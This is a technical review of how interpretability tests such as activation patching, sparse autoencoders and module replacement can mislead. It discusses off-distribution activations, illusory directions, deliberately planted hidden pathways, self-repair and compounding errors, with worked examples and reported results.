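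Trained networks are less tidy than compiled ones and often store many features in overlapping directions. Korznikov and colleagues imitated that overlap by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Most of the recovered features were common ones, so a tester who looked only at average reconstruction would not have known that the rare features were missing.

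## How later layers distort the result

In a replacement test, the tester can judge a module only by what the later layers, $D$, do with the inserted value, and must assume that they treat it as they treat the module's own outputs. $D$ was trained only on activations that real inputs produce, and the inserted value may be off-distribution, meaning that no real input produces it. $D$ may then turn a correct substitute's output into a wrong prediction, or turn a wrong substitute's output into the right prediction through a computation it doesn't normally use. Later layers can also compensate for missing information, which makes the damage from a swap look smaller than it is.

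### Leaving the natural region

Values copied from real inputs can combine into an activation that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose a module outputs two numbers, and its natural outputs fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. One input gives $c + (r, 0)$ and another gives $c + (0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc. An experimenter who patches one coordinate from the first output into the second gets

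$$\hat h = c + (r, r), \qquad \lVert \hat h - c \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

which is 41% farther from the centre than any natural output. In their more general proof, the only shapes that escape the problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. For any other shape, an experimenter who tries enough pairs will eventually leave the natural region. It needn't happen often, though. If the natural outputs fill the disc evenly, about 9% of random pairs land outside it.

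Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence that three common methods cause in real models. Adding the average difference between two classes, patching along learned directions, and inserting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction all moved activations away from the natural distribution.

Whether this difference matters depends on what the next layers do with it. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, and the difference $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, the result is unchanged. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, an unnatural size does no harm. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, but call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a computation that stays inactive on natural inputs.

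In one example, the activations of a layer of three ReLU units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. The class-A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class-B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn a class-B input into class A, the experimenter adds the class-A average minus the class-B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input to the layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
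|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both B inputs as A, but the first input's whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The apparent success on that input is therefore no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

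One proposed safeguard is to move the altered activation back to the nearest point between natural class-A activations. In this example, the score then drops to zero, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. The check proves less than it seems to, because the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A inputs, and the network gives that point a score of zero. The correction therefore also cancels the effect in the last row of the table, where only an ordinary unit was active.

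A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a separate context signal that favours it. While the signal is weak, the altered activation gives the expected answer, A. Once the signal passes 0.75, the answer becomes C, although a signal of that strength never produces C on natural inputs. A swap that causes no errors on one set of prompts may therefore cause errors on another.

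### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

Hidden pathways are a particular concern when an experimenter searches for a direction to patch. The simplest form of distributed alignment search learns a single direction $v$, of length 1, in a module's activations. Copying the value along $v$ from a source activation $h_s$ into a base activation $h_b$ gives

$$\hat h = h_b + \big(v^{\top} h_s - v^{\top} h_b\big)\, v$$

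Training adjusts the direction $v$ until these patches change the model's answers as the claim predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how training can find a direction that produces these changes even though the model doesn't use it.

One example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The third value determines the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so it is dormant.

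A patch along the diagonal between the disconnected and dormant directions, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, does change the output. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the third value had been patched. The disconnected value supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant value, which affects the output. Patching either value alone would not change the output. The parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found also mix a direction that carries information with one that affects the output.

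Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model has to keep track of which name came first. The researchers learned one direction for this in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream. They then patched along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The feed-forward layer's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so about three-quarters of the dimensions of the layer's activations are disconnected. This let the researchers remove the disconnected part of a learned direction and patch along what was left.

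| Patch | Correct name's lead removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the feed-forward layer lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of it. Another warning sign, in the first row, is that patching the whole layer had less effect than patching one direction in it. If the layer supplied later heads with information about which name came first, the whole-layer patch should have had at least as much effect, unless another part of the layer normally cancels that direction. Comparing a partial patch with a patch of the whole module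 is easy and needs no analysis of the weights.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects correct directions. In the copying network, the third hidden value carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along the connected part, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 20% of the effect remains and the test classifies the correct direction as an illusion.

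The 20% figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. The test still fails in this network after rescaling, because the illusory direction's connected part differs only in length and so also gives 5. With a single output, all patches share the same connected direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

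Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They conclude that the search found no relevant structure in the feed-forward layer, because the patch there produced the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. The correct name's lead can shrink by half without changing any prediction, for example if its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the reduction still matters, since three components with that effect would be enough to change the answer. In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues also trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction probably doesn't work for other facts.

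The dispute is partly about what to call these cases. Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about how a network represents information, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the copying network, rotating the hidden values would make the illusory direction the natural one. On either view, the patched network contains a nonzero second value that no input produces, which is the relevant problem for a claim about what the network normally does.

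### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In a trained model, nobody knows which successful patches depend on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by building such pathways into four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, and Pythia-6.9B. In one of their two tasks, the model chooses between "is" and "are", and in the other between "he" and "she".

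Each altered model received 24 extra units. A unit reads one direction $d$ of a later feed-forward layer's input, $z(x)$, and computes

$$a(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(d^{\top} z(x) - t\big)$$

where the threshold $t$ is slightly above the largest value of $d^{\top} z(x)$ on any test prompt. The units therefore do nothing until an intervention pushes the model outside its usual range. Liu and Chen built four versions. In one, the new units write directly to the output, and in another they drive a single existing neuron. A third spreads the same push over 64 neurons. The last spreads it over 128 and never lets any neuron leave its natural range, so only the combination of their values is unusual.

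Across 928 configurations, they ran 1,405,500 interventions, including ordinary activation patches, average differences and learned directions. They repeated each intervention with the added units switched off. If a successful intervention then failed, its success had come from the hidden pathway.

An obvious way to catch these false successes is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. The table shows the probability that this method, and each of the others, ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. "Visible" covers the three versions in which some unit leaves its natural range.

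| Model and task | Nearest neighbour, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in range | Projection and clamping, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, he/she | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, is/are | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, he/she | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, he/she | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
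| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, he/she | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

False successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, so distance to the nearest natural activation was mostly worse than chance at telling the two apart. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, whereas the natural mechanism often needs a larger change.

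A more elaborate measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. Its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the models that score responses in training, uses this measure to flag patches. It labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. Given Liu and Chen's results, that rule would probably miss many false successes and flag some genuine ones.

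Their own method looks at what happens after the patch. From natural runs, they record the range of each later feed-forward neuron separately for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then repeat the intervention with every later neuron clamped to its range for the answer the patched model gave. With $\mathrm{LD}$ for the difference between the two answers' logits after the intervention, and $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamp}}$ for the difference with clamping, the Hidden-Pathway Contribution is

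$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamp}})\big)}{\operatorname{median}_x |\mathrm{LD}(x)|}$$

The denominator is the model's typical lead on natural prompts. If a patch produces a lead of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical lead is 3, the score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. A change that later layers do not respond to scores zero.

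Clamping scored 0.82 or higher whenever individual neurons left their range, but these cases suit the method by design. In the version with new units, clamping is almost the same as switching the units off. In the harder version, where every neuron stays in range, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. Liu and Chen got better results by first projecting each layer's activations onto the directions in which the 30 nearest natural activations vary. But the results were still little better than chance for GPT-2 on the he/she task and no better than chance for Qwen, so they regard these pathways as an open problem.

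### How common false successes are

Searches for a direction used the planted pathways much more often than might be expected from the pathways' small size. On the he/she task, when a search ran on a model with a visible pathway, the pathway supplied most of the decision margin in 81–100% of successful patches. On the is/are task, this share was only 0.2–7% in GPT-2, which had a strong natural signal, but 47–76% in Qwen.

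In GPT-2 on the he/she task, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search cut the share of successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen kept the penalty and also barred the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal, nearly all the remaining successes used those pathways.

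Planted pathways can't show how often such pathways exist in ordinary models. To estimate this, Liu and Chen ran their clamping test on the unmodified models and measured the share of successful interventions that scored above 1. For ordinary patches, average differences and learned directions, that share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and zero in Qwen.

Restricted searches gave a different result in one of the four models, Qwen. Liu and Chen excluded the direction an ordinary search had found, along with either the one or the four directions of greatest variance. On Qwen's is/are task, 49 of 154 successes (32%) scored above 1 in one case and 47 of 155 (30%) in the other. On its he/she task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 did. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes scored above 1 when the search excluded the one direction of greatest variance.

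Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because there was no planted pathway to switch off and later layers may have compensated for the clamping. The searches also rarely succeeded. About 6% of attempts on the is/are task did, so the suspicious cases were around 2% of all attempts. These cases all occurred at the last token, where ordinary patches produced none.

The low figures are also uncertain. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of false successes when the pathway was visible, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. A figure of 0.8% is therefore good evidence that visible pathways rarely matter for ordinary interventions on these tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about pathways that keep every neuron in range. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

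### From patches to inserted functions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns patching. Grant and colleagues' measurements of sparse autoencoders come closest to a replacement test, because an autoencoder's reconstruction is the output of a separate function. The measurements show that such outputs can fall outside the natural distribution, but not how often this changes a test's result. Liu and Chen inserted no substitutes, so neither the 0.8% nor the 30% is an estimate for replacement tests.

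The disc proof covers only substitutes that combine natural values, such as the mixtures that causal scrubbing feeds to later layers. When a tester inserts a written attention pattern but keeps the head's real values, the head's output can likewise be a combination that never occurs naturally. The proof doesn't cover a function that supplies the module's whole output, because the function doesn't mix coordinates from two inputs, but its output can still fall outside the natural region. For example, if a neuron's activation always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, a rule that returns 0 or 1 is outside that range on every input.

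In a patching experiment, the researcher hopes to change the output in a particular way, and a hidden pathway can produce that change. A replacement test is supposed to leave the output the same, and unnatural activity in later layers will more often disturb the output than preserve it, so the more likely mistake is to reject a claim that is basically right. A function written in advance and then frozen would need a coincidence on input after input to pass the test through a hidden pathway. The risk is greater for a substitute trained on the model's final output, because that training, like a search for a direction, rewards any route to the right answer.

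A tester could find out by adapting the clamping test. This would mean recording the natural ranges of later neurons, then running the swapped model with and without clamping, and the original model with clamping as a control. If a substitute passes only without clamping, its success depends on unnatural activity. If it passes only with clamping, the failure without it may be due to the form of the inserted value rather than an error in the claim. Liu and Chen's version needs a choice between two answers, so a test on ordinary text would need another way to choose which natural runs to compare with.

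### Self-repair

Even a perfectly natural set of later layers can mislead a tester, because later parts of a network often compensate when an earlier part changes. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it using a head's direct effect, which is what its output contributes to the correct token's logit without passing through any later layer. Then

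$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head should lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else changes. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have compensated for the other 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of the recovery came from other attention layers, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the model's favoured token, but lowered it less when an earlier layer stopped promoting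 it. The model had been trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected of causing self-repair because it trains a network to cope with missing activations.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much individual heads contribute to self-repair in GPT-2 Small. They removed the three heads that copy the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. If a later component $c$ contributes $x_c$ to the correct name's lead before the removal and $y_c$ after it, its share of the repair is

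$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all components after the removed heads. Two negative heads, which mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens, supplied 39%. One of them was L10H7, the copy-suppression head, which had less to suppress once the earlier heads stopped promoting the name. Other heads had contributed little before the removal and began to support the correct name after it.

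Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair after removing individual attention heads on ordinary training text. They found it in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied so much from token to token that no fixed percentage described it. Sometimes later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair requires no backup mechanism. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If no later layer reacts, and the size becomes $S'$, the change in the logit is

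$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by $0.51 - 0.30 = 0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. By a rough estimate, this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. Zero ablation tends to change the scale most, which is another reason to avoid it as a baseline.

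### What self-repair does to the scores

Self-repair can make a bad substitute look harmless. Suppose a module adds 1 to the correct token's logit, a substitute adds nothing, and later layers restore 70% of any shortfall. The logit falls by only 0.3, so a tester who allows a drop of up to 0.35 would pass the substitute. Ablating the module would reveal the problem, because removing it also lowers the logit by 0.3.

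Dividing the damage from the substitute by the damage from ablation corrects for repair by later layers only if they repair both kinds of damage equally. In these made-up cases, the substitute supplies half of what the module does, and the score is one minus the ratio of the drop from substitution to the drop from ablation.

| Repair by later layers | Drop after ablation | Drop after the swap | Score |
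|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 70% of any shortfall | 0.3 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 70%, but only after ablation | 0.3 | 0.5 | −67% |
| 70%, but only after the swap | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |

The third case could arise if a backup head responds only when the module's signal is completely absent. A mediocre substitute would then do worse than no substitute, because it keeps the backup inactive. The last case could arise with resampling. If part of a head's output signals to later heads that the name has already been copied, an output taken from another sentence would carry the same signal and prevent the repair. Rushing and Nanda found that adding some heads' output back to their own input makes those heads contribute less. This is consistent with such a signal, but they present the idea as speculation.

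Repair by later layers seems to be less of a concern in searches for circuits, which only have to separate important components from unimportant ones. It matters more for a replacement score, which depends on the size of the damage. To remove the repair, the tester can repeat the test with the outputs of all later modules frozen at their values from the original run. The result shows how much of the module's direct effect the substitute reproduces. Freezing also blocks the module's real influence on later layers, so the tester needs the ordinary score as well. Freezing just the final scale removes only the repair due to rescaling.

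The problem may be smaller for some of the most-studied heads. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

### When many modules change at once

Replacing many modules adds another difficulty, because each substitute receives an input that earlier substitutes have already changed. Write $\varepsilon_\ell$ for the error in the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $\delta_\ell$ for the new error made by that layer's substitute. For small errors,

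$$\varepsilon_\ell \approx (I + J_\ell)\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

where $I$ passes the old error along the residual stream and $J_\ell$ describes how the layer itself responds to it. Suppose every layer adds an error of 1 in the same direction. After 18 layers, the total is 18 if the layers leave earlier errors alone. It is about 46 if each layer enlarges them by 10%, and 8.5 if each shrinks them by 10%. The individual errors may also grow, since a substitute trained on natural inputs has had no practice on altered ones.

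The damage to the outputs depends on how the errors combine. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be two substitutes' errors by the time they reach the final layers. By the second-order approximation, swapping in both gives a KL divergence of about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_1^{\top} H \delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_2^{\top} H \delta_2 + \delta_1^{\top} H \delta_2$$

The first two terms are the damage each swap does alone. The last term is positive if the errors reinforce each other, and two identical errors do four times the damage of one. It is negative if the errors cancel, and about zero on average if they are unrelated.

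Testers can learn how errors interact by swapping different subsets of components. If replacing every component does much more damage than the single swaps add up to, the errors are reinforcing each other or growing in later layers. If replacing every component does less damage than replacing only some, some substitutes are cancelling the errors of others, so a good overall score is weak evidence about any one substitute.

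A 28-layer model has about 268 million subsets of layers, too many to test, so Hu and colleagues evaluated their transcoder adapters on three series of replacements: one layer at a time, the first $k$ layers, and the last $k$. Replacing the last $k$ layers gives the first substitute a natural input, so it shows how errors build up from there. Replacing the first $k$ shows whether the original later layers can work with what the substitutes produce. The KL divergence fell steadily as they put back more of the original layers, which suggests that each adapter imitated its own layer instead of relying on later ones to correct it. Partial swaps also exposed a weakness in the version trained without the bridging loss that the squared error of its activations had not revealed.

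When a tester replaces one layer, the original layers after it may compensate for some of the damage, an effect called self-repair. In a full swap, substitutes replace those later layers too. The substitutes learned from natural runs, where there was nothing to repair, so they may not compensate at all. A set of substitutes could therefore score well one at a time and fail together, even if their errors were unrelated. Freezing the later modules' outputs during the single swaps would show how much of each good score depended on self-repair.
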